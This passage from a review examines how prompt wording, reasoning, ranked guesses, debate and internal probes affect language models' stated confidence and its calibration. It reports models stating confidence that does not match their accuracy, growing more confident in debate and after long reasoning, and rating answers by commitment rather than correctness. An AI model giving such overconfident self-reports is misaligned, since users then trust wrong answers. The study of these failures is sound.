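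Estimates were higher for the expert and lower for the layman, while accuracy hardly changed. The prompt for the estimate described a person called A, such as an expert in physics, and asked how many questions A could answer, so it was reasonable to expect more from an expert than from a layman. The estimates went wrong because the researchers compared them with answers from a model that knew just as much in either role. The result therefore doesn't show that a layman role cures overconfidence or that an expert role worsens it.

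Their experiment on demographic roles is closer to an ordinary prompt fix, because they assigned the model a race, a gender and an age group, then asked how many questions "you" could answer. Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B became underconfident in every role, again with little change in accuracy. Their confidence was lower in female roles than in male ones, and lower for ages 18 to 24 and over 55 than for ages in between. GPT-4o's confidence varied much less.

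Assigning a role can therefore lower the model's stated confidence, but the size of the drop depends on what the model associates with that kind of person, not on how often its answers are right. For the same reason, assigning an expert role to get better answers may raise stated confidence without improving the answers, although this study didn't test that directly.

### Why one cut cannot suit every question

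Suppose a cautious instruction lowers a model's stated confidence by 20 percentage points on every answer. Without the instruction, the model states 88% confidence every time. It answers equal numbers of easy and hard questions and gets 95% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones right, so it is 7 points underconfident on the easy questions and 28 points overconfident on the hard ones.

| Stated on easy / hard questions | Gap on easy (points) | Gap on hard (points) | Overall gap (points) | Brier | AUROC |
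|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88% / 88%, before the instruction | −7 | +28 | +10.5 | 0.185 | 0.50 |
| 68% / 68%, after a 20-point cut | −27 | +8 | −9.5 | 0.183 | 0.50 |
| 77.5% / 77.5%, the best uniform cut | −17.5 | +17.5 | 0 | 0.174 | 0.50 |
| 95% / 60%, matching each kind of question | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.144 | 0.75 |

The cut makes the model's confidence much more accurate on the hard questions and much less accurate on the easy ones, so the average size of the two gaps stays at 17.5 points. No uniform cut of up to 28 points can change that average, because every point it removes from the gap on hard questions adds a point to the gap on easy ones. The best uniform cut brings the overall gap and ECE to zero, but the model's confidence still differs from its accuracy by 17.5 points on every question.

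The 20-point cut in confidence may still be worth making where confident mistakes are harmful and answers are easy to check. But if people check every answer below 80%, the cut means they check every answer, which they could have done without asking the model for its confidence.

Real models can show even larger differences between kinds of question. When Xu and colleagues simply asked GPT-4o for its confidence, it got 94.8% of high school biology questions right, with an ECE of 0.029. On expert-level chemistry questions, it got 35.0% right, with an ECE of 0.485. Cutting its stated confidence by 20 points would leave the model between 17 and 23 points underconfident in biology, where it had been almost perfectly calibrated. In chemistry, it could still be more than 28 points overconfident.

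To avoid this, an instruction must specify which answers need correcting, in which direction and by how much. "Be cautious" gives only a direction, which in this example is wrong for half the questions. "Take 20 points off" adds an amount but still doesn't separate the two kinds of question. A more useful instruction for GPT-4o would be to keep confidence near 95% on high school biology and lower it to about 35% on expert chemistry.

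Someone would have to measure the model's accuracy on each kind of question before writing that instruction, and again whenever the model changes. The model would also have to classify each question correctly, which is easy when the subject and level are obvious but much harder when two questions look alike and the model can answer only one of them correctly.

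## Does asking for reasons, alternatives or counterarguments help?

An instruction to be cautious tells a model to lower its confidence but gives it no information about the question. If the model instead explains how it reached its answer, lists alternatives or argues against itself, it may find a reason to change its confidence, and that reason will differ from question to question.

Step-by-step reasoning often improves calibration, mainly because more of the answers are right. It can also make a model more confident in the answers it still gets wrong. Asking for several guesses or estimates has helped some models and harmed others, and very little evidence exists on whether self-critique makes stated confidence more accurate.

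### Reasoning before the number

Working through a problem may expose a missing fact or a doubtful step and lead a model to lower its confidence. It can also lead the model to correct its answer, as it often did in Fang and colleagues' tests.

In tests by Zhou and colleagues, adding reasoning to plain confidence prompts lowered average ECE by 12 points for GPT-3.5 and 13 for GPT-4. More accurate answers again seem to explain much of the benefit. On Object Counting, Llama 3 70B's ECE fell from 0.502 to 0.087, but its AUROC stayed at 0.50, which means its confidence was still no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The paper's other figures imply that the model stated close to 100% confidence throughout, and that its ECE fell because its accuracy rose from about 50% to 91%.

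Most leading models now reason before they answer, so the effect of longer reasoning matters more. By the time a model states its confidence, its own reasoning is part of the text it is continuing. If the model settled on an answer early, the rest of the reasoning may argue only for that answer. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) hypothesizes that longer reasoning makes the text more consistent with itself, which raises the stated confidence. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) offers some indirect support. When the researchers substituted other answers, the internal components that inflate confidence responded to whichever answer the model was committed to, largely regardless of whether it was right.

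*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) looked at questions that models got wrong at every level of reasoning effort. Accuracy on these questions is zero by construction, so ECE equals the average stated confidence. Between the low and high settings, that average rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude. But this comparison leaves out every question that longer reasoning fixed, so it doesn't show that calibration got worse overall.

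*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) reports a larger effect. The researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Flash statements from reports by the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, and asked how much confidence experts had assigned to each one. Without reasoning, the model's estimates were 6 points too high on average. With up to 384 tokens of reasoning, they were 21.3 points too high. On a second dataset, the excess grew from 15.6 to 35.6 points. However, a model that is bad at predicting experts' confidence could still be good at judging its own answers.

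Longer reasoning had the opposite effect in *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025), which used problems with many correct solutions. With short reasoning, models stayed confident as the problems became more complex, even though they found a much smaller share of the solutions. With long reasoning, their confidence fell as complexity rose. Repeated reflection also helped them find more solutions and reduced overconfidence. The results may differ because each new solution is evidence that the earlier list was incomplete, whereas more reasoning about a question with one answer can repeat the same mistake.

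The timing of the confidence request also matters. *CALIBER* (2026) points out that confidence given before reasoning estimates whether the model can solve the question, while confidence given afterwards estimates whether one particular answer is right. The two can reasonably differ, so a change isn't necessarily a sign of bias.

### Ranking several guesses

Another prompt, called Top-K, asks for the model's $K$ best guesses with a probability for each. A model that would have written "Sydney, 90%" when asked for the capital of Australia might instead write "Canberra 55%, Sydney 40%, Melbourne 5%". If the probabilities have to add up to 100%, every point given to another answer leaves one less for the leading answer.

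Asking a model to list alternative answers and give each a probability helps when the alternatives are plausible. When they aren't, the model may take probability away from a correct answer just to fill the list. It can also put 95% on its first guess and divide the rest among answers included only as filler.

Zhou and colleagues compared asking for a single answer with asking for five ranked guesses, using step-by-step reasoning in both cases. The table shows ECE for the single answer first, then for the ranked guesses.

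| Question set | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 0.101 → 0.196 | 0.050 → 0.102 |
| Law | 0.397 → 0.167 | 0.228 → 0.230 |
| Date Understanding | 0.234 → 0.261 | 0.137 → 0.275 |
| StrategyQA | 0.220 → 0.140 | 0.118 → 0.211 |
| Business ethics | 0.300 → 0.124 | 0.078 → 0.111 |
| Average | 0.250 → 0.178 | 0.122 → 0.186 |

The Top-K prompt lowered GPT-3.5's average ECE by 7 points and raised Llama 3's by 6. AUROC also improved for GPT-3.5, from 0.564 to 0.652, and worsened for Llama 3, from 0.565 to 0.541. But the two models ended up with almost the same ECE, 0.178 and 0.186. They differed mainly in their starting ECE, which was much higher for GPT-3.5.

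The researchers combined the ranked guesses into a single score using a method from Xiong and colleagues, so the results reflect more than the written percentages. Another table in the same paper gives GPT-3.5 a higher starting ECE on arithmetic (0.203) and dates (0.308). With those figures, both of its increases would become decreases. Llama 3's starting figures are the same in both tables.

### Medical images

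Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, tested Top-K and several other prompts on 2,012 questions about medical images, including X-rays and CT and MRI scans. They used eight open vision-language models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3 and LLaVA-NeXT families, with between 2 and 38 billion parameters. Every model was overconfident. The researchers concluded that, except for Top-K, no prompting strategy consistently improved calibration, and most variations on a plain confidence request failed to help and often did harm.

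That exception depends on an average over the three models with seven or eight billion parameters. On open questions, where the model writes its own answer, Top-K lowered their average ECE from 0.419 to 0.356. Nearly all of the improvement came from InternVL3-8B, which went from 0.353 to 0.140. LLaVA-NeXT-7B improved slightly, and Qwen3-VL-8B got worse. Averaging the paper's figures over all eight models gives a more mixed picture:

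| Prompt | ECE, yes-or-no questions | Models improved | ECE, open questions | Models improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.209 | | 0.422 | |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.262 | 0 of 8 | 0.405 | 5 of 8 |
| Threat of punishment | 0.213 | 3 of 8 | 0.437 | 0 of 8 |
| Three ranked guesses | 0.276 | 2 of 8 | 0.360 | 6 of 8 |

Top-K did best on open questions and worst on yes-or-no ones, probably because the prompt required three guesses with probabilities adding up to 100%, even when only two answers were possible. On yes-or-no questions, AUROC fell below 0.45 in four models, and to 0.294 in InternVL3-38B, which means that model was usually more confident when it was wrong than when it was right. Top-K might have done much better on these questions with two guesses instead of three.

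Step-by-step reasoning raised ECE on yes-or-no questions in every model, meaning that confidence scores matched actual accuracy less closely. In six of the models, it also raised AUROC, so the scores better separated right answers from wrong ones. A threat of punishment, similar to the one Ding and colleagues tested, raised ECE on open questions in all eight models, but only by 0.015 on average.

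Byun and colleagues also tried asking for confidence in a separate message after the answer. This gave an ECE between 0.74 and 0.91 for seven models on open questions. Calibration errors that large are only plausible if the grader marked most of the answers wrong, and it marked every open answer from LLaVA-NeXT-34B wrong. With another prompt, the same models answered 34% to 59% of the open questions correctly. The separate-message prompt left out the usual answer format, so the models may have written long replies that the grader failed to match to the reference answers. If so, the result is weak evidence about the effect of asking for confidence separately.

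### Supplying the alternatives

The prompt can also include alternative answers. Chhikara (2025), in *Mind the Confidence Gap*, took this idea from experiments in which people considered the opposite of their first judgment. GPT-4o mini wrote three plausible wrong answers to each question, and nine models then chose from those and the right answer. In the comparison condition, the models answered without any options.

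The options lowered ECE in 25 of 27 combinations of model and question set. GPT-4o's largest change was on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, where its ECE fell from 0.450 to 0.037. But its accuracy also rose from 35% to 73%, because the options included the right answer. This 38-point rise is nearly as large as the 41-point fall in ECE, so the model could have become much better calibrated without becoming any less confident.

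The two exceptions were GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo on TriviaQA, which was already easy for them. GPT-4o's ECE rose from 0.071 to 0.083, and GPT-4 Turbo's from 0.025 to 0.048. Chhikara suggests that the options inflated their confidence. That can't fully explain GPT-4o's result. It got 95.5% of the questions right, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.045 of its ECE, and the rest, nearly half, must be underconfidence. The options may have lowered its confidence in answers that it would otherwise have given with high confidence.

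A user who doesn't know the answer can't be sure that a list of options includes it. If every option is wrong, the model may choose one and become more confident in it because it rejected the others. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) has the model generate the alternative answers itself, so the user doesn't need to prepare a list.

### "Could you be wrong?"

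A self-critique prompt leaves the first answer alone and asks the model to look for faults in it. The idea is that the model may know about an objection but not mention it unless someone asks. Hills (2025), in *Could you be wrong*, tried exactly that question on ChatGPT-4o in July 2025, in three demonstrations:

- The model had to assign words such as "home" and "salary" to either Sara or John. It gave the family words to Sara and the career words to John. After the follow-up, it said that it had followed gender stereotypes.
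- It answered a multiple-choice question about a disorder of the Glianorex, an organ that researchers had invented for a test. It chose one of the medical options, although "I don't know or cannot answer" was available. After the follow-up, it said that the disorder appeared to be fictional.
- It described the "too much choice" effect, the idea that people with more options choose less often or less happily, without mentioning the evidence against it. After the follow-up, it brought up failed replications and publication bias.

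Hills ran each demonstration more than ten times with consistent results, and found similar behavior in Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The extra information was useful, and in the second case it included the one fact that should have ruled out the original answer.

These demonstrations don't show that the question improves calibration. The models gave no confidence scores, and Hills didn't compare the question with a neutral follow-up such as "Tell me more". All three first answers also contained errors, so a model that replies "Yes, I could be wrong" to everything would pass, even though it would cast the same doubt on its right answers. A similar challenge seems to have made DeepSeek-VL2 switch from calling all its answers certain to calling them all uncertain. A proper test would ask the question after both right and wrong answers, and collect a confidence score before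 and after asking it.

Self-critique can also make a model more overconfident. The model may raise an objection, answer it weakly and become more confident because it treats the objection as resolved. Hills's demonstrations couldn't detect this because they didn't include a confidence score.

### Debate

Debate makes counterarguments harder to avoid because an opponent makes them. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, ran three-round policy debates among ten models, including o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini. After each speech, a model privately stated its chance of winning. From the second round on, it had seen its opponent's earlier speeches.

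Exactly one side can win, so the two sides' stated chances of winning should add up to 100% and average 50%. Any average above 50% is overconfidence, which the study can therefore measure without the usual need to know who won.

| Debate | Opening | Rebuttal | Closing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between different models | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% |
| Between copies of one model | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% |
| Between copies, with each side's bets visible to the other | 63.5% | 69.4% | 74.2% |
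| Between copies told that their chance was exactly 50% | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% |

Hearing opposing arguments made the models more confident on average. Their average confidence was already almost 23 points too high before they had seen any of those arguments, and it was 33 points too high by the end. In 61.7% of the debates between different models, both sides finished at least 75% confident of winning, although one of them should have lost confidence at some point.

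The prompt in the last row, which gave the models the correct figure of 50%, is similar to telling a model its own accuracy. It brought the average opening bet to 50.0%, though individual models still varied (Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 36%). The average then rose by seven points over the debate.

Each model also wrote speeches for the side it had to defend, so every round added arguments for that side. Something similar can happen when a model reasons at length about an answer it has already chosen. Debate makes the problem worse by assigning sides in advance and rewarding persuasion.

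Prasad and Nguyen found that models' confidence rose less when the prompt told them to think through why they would win but also to consider explicitly why the opponent could win. Average confidence rose by 3 points, from 67.0% to 70.1%, instead of the usual 10 or 11, but the models still finished 20 points too confident. Telling the models that they faced a highly skilled opponent, when it was really a copy of themselves, limited the rise to 6.7 points.

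These results concern confidence in winning a debate, which depends on performance and the judge as well as on who is right. Prasad and Nguyen tried to identify the winners with AI judges, but the judges disagreed with each other and sometimes with their own earlier verdicts. Without reliable verdicts, they could show that average confidence was too high, but not whether stronger debaters were more confident than weaker ones.

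### Several estimates with weights

Averaging several guesses often gives a better estimate than any one of them, because errors in opposite directions cancel. A prompt can ask a model for five estimates in one reply, each weighted by how likely it is to be right. In one example, GPT-6.1 Sol estimated the chance that a keen birdwatcher drives a truck for a living and belongs to a birdwatching club. It gave 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, with most of the weight on 1% and 2%. The weighted average was 1.925%, close to the 2% it had given when asked for one number.

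In November 2026, Jhang's *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* tested this method on judgments about probabilities in the world, such as the chance that a statement about someone is true, and not on the model's confidence in its own answers. It therefore tests the idea behind the prompt more directly than the prompt's effect on verbalized confidence.

The main cohort contained GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-8B and Gemini 3.8 Flash at two reasoning settings. Only one of 45 preregistered tests found an effect clearly larger than the threshold Jhang had set in advance for practical importance, and that effect was harmful. In that test, gpt-oss-120b was told that an event had happened and then asked for its probability, so the right answer was 100%. Asking for five weighted estimates increased its error by 10.7 points. The same request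 reduced Claude Sonnet 5.5's error by 4.2 points.

The effect on anchoring also depended on the model. Jhang measured how far estimates followed an irrelevant random number, where 0 means not at all and 1 means completely. Asking for five estimates cut this from 0.95 to 0.34 for Qwen3-8B but increased it from 0.04 to 0.20 for gpt-oss-120b. As with Top-K, the model with a large problem improved and the one with almost none got worse. These figures are descriptive averages and don't confirm an effect.

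A later experiment separated the request for weights from the act of applying them. It used Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4 26B, Nemotron 3.5 120B and Spark X2.6, so its results don't cover GPT-6.1 Sol or Claude Sonnet 5.5. Some of its problems required Bayesian updating from a base rate. Suppose 1% of cases are positive, and a test catches 90% of those but also wrongly flags 10% of the rest. The chance that a flagged case is positive is

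$$\frac{0.01\times0.9}{0.01\times0.9+0.99\times0.1}\approx 8.3\%$$

The other problems asked for the combined success rate of two groups, and some gave failure rates instead of success rates. The table shows the average distance from the correct probability.

| Prompt | Error on Bayesian problems (points) | Error on combined groups (points) |
|---|---|---|
| One estimate | 5.05 | 7.89 |
| One estimate after step-by-step arithmetic | 0.76 | 0.00 |
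| Several estimates without weights | 7.75 | 0.08 |
| Several estimates with weights | 10.51 | 2.13 |

On the Bayesian problems, asking for several estimates was worse than asking for one, and asking for weights added another 2.75 points of error. Using the weights made almost no difference, since the error was 10.51 points with them and 10.56 when Jhang took a simple average of the same estimates. Asking for weights must therefore have changed the estimates themselves, perhaps because the models filled out a list instead of doing the calculation.

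Estimates within one reply also tend to share the same mistake. A model that ignores the base rate in the example above might write 80%, 85%, 90%, 92% and 95%. Their average, 88%, is about as far from 8.3% as the individual guesses. On the combined groups, however, several estimates did far better than one, though no better than doing the arithmetic.

Jhang also found no reliable overall benefit from asking a model to commit to a single estimate before listing others, in a preregistered test on the four later models. A much smaller pilot, with only four problems per prompt, had suggested that this helped. In the pilot, asking GPT-4o mini for five free estimates raised its error from 10.9 to 19.3 points, while asking for the single estimate first lowered it to 7.3.

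Some prompts that ask a model to break a problem into steps are less safe than the arithmetic prompt. In an exploratory test, Jhang had models fill in a starting probability, the shift due to the evidence and a final estimate. Nemotron's error on Bayesian problems, averaged over several answer scales, fell from 24.1 to 16.7 points, but GPT-4o mini's rose from 15.7 to 25.4. The GPT-4o mini result resembles the failure of Schoenegger and colleagues' Bayesian forecasting prompt.

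## Why can the stated number move without the knowledge behind it?

Prompts that call for caution or supply a track record can change a model's stated confidence a lot without doing much to help it tell right answers from wrong ones. This is likely because working out an answer and writing a confidence score depend partly on different things inside the model, so a prompt can change the score alone.

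Experiments on open models support much of this explanation. These models contain information about whether their answers will be right, but the stated number only partly reflects it. The number also depends on things unrelated to accuracy, such as whether the answer appears in the user's turn or the model's. Still, the number and the knowledge aren't completely separate, since some prompts do improve discrimination. The information inside the models is also often more limited than the phrase "hidden knowledge" suggests.

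### Reading a model's activations

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In a model with seven billion parameters, each list has several thousand entries, and you can picture it as a point in a space with that many dimensions.

To find out what the activations contain, researchers train a probe. This is usually a simple formula that multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results to predict something, such as whether the model's answer is right. The weights define a direction in the space, and moving the activations along that direction raises the probe's prediction. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions $a$ and $b$ agree:

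$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two directions are the same, −1 when they are opposite and 0 when they are at right angles, or orthogonal. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two directions picked at random are almost always close to orthogonal. A similarity near zero therefore means only that the directions are unrelated.

### Separate directions for accuracy and confidence

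In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. One prompt asked the model to solve a problem and didn't mention confidence. Another asked how confident it was that it could solve the problem, but told it not to try. In the base version of Qwen2.5 7B, the best accuracy probe explained 55% of the variation in the model's success rate on new questions, and the best confidence probe explained 85% of the variation in its stated confidence. The cosine similarity between the accuracy and confidence probes' directions stayed below 0.04 in every layer.

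Two quantities can be correlated even if their probe directions are orthogonal, so the researchers ran a stricter test. After they deleted the ten directions most useful for predicting accuracy, the confidence probe kept at least 96% of its predictive power. When they deleted the confidence directions instead, the accuracy probe kept between 72% and 96%.

They also tested whether the confidence direction controls the written number. They asked the same questions under 11 instructions, some nearly identical to SteerConf's cautious prompts, and subtracted the activations behind low scores from those behind high scores. Adding the difference to Llama's activations raised its average stated confidence on mathematics problems from 45% to 86%, and subtracting it lowered the average to 18%. Each comparison used a single question, so the direction mostly captures the effect of the wording, not the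 question's difficulty. This is about as close as these experiments come to showing what a cautious instruction does inside a model.

The similarity between the accuracy and confidence directions reached +0.26 when the prompt asked only for a confidence score, but fell as low as −0.63 when a single prompt asked for both a score and a solution. For this comparison, Miao and Ungar computed each direction by subtracting one group's average activations from another's. The two figures come from different layers (21 and 15), so the drop within any one layer is probably smaller.

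The researchers call this "reasoning contamination" and suggest that the model mistakes effort for competence. That is hard to reconcile with their method, because they took the activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. In the joint prompt, they also asked for the score before the solution. The change must have come from requesting a score and a solution together. The paper also doesn't report whether higher stated scores went with lower accuracy, and opposed directions don't prove that they did.

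Finally, the researchers used the accuracy probe to choose a separate adjustment for each question. On the mathematics problems, ECE fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen. A cautious sentence in a prompt can't adjust the score this way because it isn't based on the probe's estimate.

Other probes have found information that the stated number doesn't reflect. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, report that probes were much better calibrated than the stated confidence of an eight-billion-parameter forecasting model. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) describes probes that detect when an error has corrupted a model's chain of reasoning. In that study, the stated confidence acted more like a yes-or-no check on whether the final answer looked plausible.

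### Components that push the number up

*Wired for Overconfidence* traced excess confidence to specific parts of Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B. The researchers measured how strongly each model favored confidence scores of 70 or more over scores of 30 or less. They then looked for the components responsible, using questions the model had answered wrongly but with high confidence.

In both models, a small group of components in the middle and later layers produced most of the lean toward high scores. Cutting the 3,000 most important connections, fewer than 0.6% of the total, removed between 74% and 79% of that lean. Mostly the same components appeared across different sets of questions. But in Qwen, only about three of the ten most important components for stating confidence were also among the ten most important for retrieving the fact.

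The researchers then subtracted the overconfident pattern from the ten most important components, at various strengths. The table shows the results on PopQA, a set of factual questions.

| Strength | Qwen2.5 3B: ECE | Qwen2.5 3B: Brier | Llama 3.2 3B: ECE | Llama 3.2 3B: Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.492 | 0.430 | 0.570 | 0.495 |
| 0.3 | 0.245 | 0.193 | 0.338 | 0.287 |
| 0.5 | 0.111 | 0.130 | 0.063 | 0.146 |
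| 0.6 | 0.145 | 0.146 | 0.020 | 0.161 |
| 0.8 | 0.170 | 0.170 | 0.031 | 0.163 |

Both models improved greatly up to a middle strength, then the gains leveled off or partly reversed. The best strength varied, and on MMLU exam questions Llama's ECE was still falling at a strength of 0.8.

Qwen's reversal looks like overshoot. At a strength of 0.8, its ECE and Brier score were both 0.170, exactly what a model would get by stating 0% confidence in every answer and being right 17% of the time. If 17% was its accuracy, stating 17% every time would have given a Brier score of 0.141, not much worse than the 0.130 Qwen achieved at the best strength. Most of the improvement therefore came from lowering confidence overall, and little from better discrimination between right and wrong answers. Llama shows signs of flattening, since its ECE improved between 0.5 and 0.6 while its Brier score got worse.

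### The same answer in someone else's turn

If stated confidence measured only how likely an answer is to be right, it shouldn't depend on who gave the answer. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested this with six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, and with GPT-5.2. They showed each model an MMLU question with an answer, which they placed either in the model's own earlier turn or in the user's message. Then they asked how confident it was that the answer was correct.

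All the models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own:

| How the model gave its confidence | Extra confidence, average of six open models (points) | Extra confidence, GPT-5.2 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| P(True), from token probabilities | 15.8 | 7.6 |
| Percentage | 18.1 | 11.2 |
| Seven-step scale from "very low" to "very high" | 26.8 | 22.2 |

The paper's headline figure of up to 26% is close to the open models' average on the word scale. The effect on that scale varied widely between models, with 46 points in Qwen3 30B and 2.5 points in Llama 3.1 70B.

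On MMLU, most of the model's "own" answers were ones it wouldn't have chosen, because the researchers put each of the four options in its turn. The prompts also differed slightly in wording, with "your answer" in one and "the answer" in the other. So the effect comes from how the conversation presents the answer, not necessarily from the model having produced it.

The model's stated confidence also seems to depend on whether the model produced the answer. In the substitution test from *Wired for Overconfidence*, replacing the model's answer in its own turn with an irrelevant one ("board game" for a man's occupation) reduced its lean toward high confidence scores about as much as replacing it with the correct one, at least in the cases the researchers selected.

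Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest moving the model's answer into the user's message before asking for confidence. On MMLU, this lowered ECE by an average of 0.179 when models stated their confidence as a percentage. But three quarters of the options in that test were wrong, and the models were far too confident in them, so almost any general reduction in confidence would have lowered ECE. Before the move, the average scores for the four options added up to at least 198%, although only one option could be right. Afterward, the total was lower but still at least 135%. The main comparison reports ECE and Brier scores, not AUROC, so it doesn't show whether the change made right answers easier to tell from wrong ones.

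### Confidence as commitment

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, proposes that the stated number mainly reflects how ready a model is to stand behind its answer. Eight models, including GPT-4o, Gemma 4 31B, Kimi K2 Think and a preview of Gemini 3 Flash, answered questions and rated their confidence. Later, each model saw its answer again and chose either to give it to a user or to say "I don't know".

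Stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right, by an average of 0.16 in AUROC. Token probabilities did not reliably predict one better than the other.

That gap could appear even if a model's score were a genuine estimate of its chance of being right. If the model withheld every answer below 60%, the score would perfectly predict whether it answered but imperfectly predict correctness, because some answers marked 90% would be wrong. To rule this out, Kumaran took the four models that answered without extended reasoning and removed the part of their stated confidence that token probability could explain. The remainder still predicted whether a model would commit to its answer (median AUROC 0.64), but it predicted correctness no better than chance (median AUROC 0.49).

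The argument assumes that the stated number contains almost no evidence about correctness beyond what token probability already captures. This is reasonable for these four models, because token probability clearly predicted correctness better than stated confidence did, but less so for the reasoning models, where stated confidence was the better predictor in four of seven comparisons.

Gemma 4's activations fit the commitment account. Just after the model answered, before it had the option to say "I don't know", a probe could predict whether it would later choose that option with an AUROC of 0.94. A probe for correctness reached only 0.66, and the two probes' directions were almost orthogonal, with a cosine similarity of −0.01.

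If stated confidence is largely a sign of commitment, an instruction to be cautious could make a model less willing to commit to any of its answers without changing its evidence about which ones are wrong. The experiment didn't test this directly. It compared cautious and neutral versions of the later choice and found no significant effect on the gap, but the models had already stated their confidence by then.

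### Numbers, words and phrases

The form of the reply also affects how much uncertainty a model expresses. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026) gave Qwen3 4B short stories about hidden objects. In one, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box, but not the white one, and the question is whether it is in the blue one. It could also be in the red one, so the model should express doubt.

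When the model completed a sentence such as "The pencil…", it was wrongly certain in 14% of these undecidable cases. That rose to 27% when it could answer "I don't know" and to 80% when it had to give a score from 1 to 5. The comparison is a little unfair to the scoring format, because the researchers counted only a 5 as certain and asked for a score without an answer. A model could reasonably write 5 to mean it was sure the question had no definite answer.

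The researchers then found 20 internal features, or recurring patterns of activation, that pushed the model toward words such as "might". Boosting them corrected 32 of the 34 errors in the sentence format. Tripling them made the model switch to "I don't know" in 30 of 82 cases, but it lowered the score below 5 in only one of 241 cases. So the stated number can also stay the same while the model's other signs of uncertainty change.

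Asking for confidence in words instead of numbers isn't a dependable remedy. In the tests by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, the word scale gave a lower expected calibration error than percentages in five of the six open models, but it was also more sensitive to whose turn the answer appeared in. Kumaran found no significant difference between words and numbers in how much more closely confidence tracked the model's commitment to an answer than the answer's correctness. Numbers failed completely in one case, where Gemma 4 wrote 100 in more than 98% of its replies to a set of exam questions.

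A model's confidence can also vary with the phrases in its reasoning. In *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning*, Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) looked for phrases that went with high or low confidence in seven models. They measured confidence mainly by the probability of the chosen option, not by a stated number. Some phrases that sound doubtful, including combinations with "wait", "hmm" and "perhaps", went with higher confidence. Phrases about checking for mistakes often went with lower confidence.

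Telling the models to avoid five of the confidence-raising phrases improved AUROC in six of the seven models. Qwen2.5's AUROC rose from 0.587 to 0.777, but its accuracy also rose, from 27% to 50%. Since 27% is close to guessing, the instruction may have fixed a more basic problem with its answers. Encouraging the same phrases also lowered ECE in five of the seven models, so the effect can't be as simple as removing words that cause overconfidence.

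### Can a change in reporting improve discrimination?

If a prompt affects only how a model reports its confidence, it might seem that discrimination can't improve. That is true for simple shifts, but not in general. Let $z$ be an internal signal of how likely an answer is to be right, and let $f_w$ be the rule that turns it into a written score when the prompt has wording $w$:

$$p=f_w(z)$$

A prompt wording that lowers the scores without reordering them leaves AUROC unchanged. Wording that bunches the scores together usually lowers AUROC, as identical exemplar scores did in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. But if the original prompt produced the same score for nearly every answer, a new wording can restore some of the ranking.

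For example, suppose the internal signal is strong for 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. With a plain prompt, the model writes 100% every time, so AUROC is 0.5. With a cautious prompt, it writes 90% when the signal is strong and 30% when it is weak. AUROC is now

$$0.8\times0.7+\tfrac12(0.8\times0.3+0.2\times0.7)=0.75$$

The prompt has only made the model report a difference that was already there, without adding any knowledge about the questions. This could explain why SteerConf's very cautious prompt raised GPT-3.5's AUROC on Object Counting. It also suggests that cautious prompts help most when a model's scores have bunched at the top, and much less when they already vary.

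So AUROC alone can't show whether a prompt has improved the model's judgment or affected only its reporting. Some prompts clearly affect more than reporting, because making a model reason or avoid certain phrases can change its answers and the evidence available for judging them.

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) found in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* that Gemma 3 27B bases its stated confidence on an assessment of its answer that it forms before anyone asks for one. The model stores this assessment at the line break after the answer and retrieves it when it writes a score. When the researchers replaced the activations there with those from a low-confidence answer, the stated confidence fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. The assessment contained information beyond the token probabilities, and the stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.71.

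This suggests that the position of an instruction could matter. An instruction that comes before the answer could affect the model's assessment of that answer, while one that comes after can only change how the model uses the assessment it has already stored. Most prompt fixes put all their instructions in one message before the answer, and none of these studies of model internals compares the two positions.

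### How much hidden knowledge is there?

A successful probe doesn't always reveal self-knowledge. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard. A probe that detects hard questions will predict the model's errors quite well, even if it has no information about why a particular answer is wrong.

In *Knowing Without Naming* (2026), models rated from 0 to 100 whether they knew an answer, and these ratings predicted failure no better than chance. Other signals from the same models did better, with AUROCs from 0.52 to 0.84, but the average failure rate of five other models on the same item predicted failure better than any of them. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), activations from early in the reasoning added little to predictions across questions once the analysis accounted for difficulty. They could still help to separate right from wrong answers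 to the same question, which difficulty can't explain.

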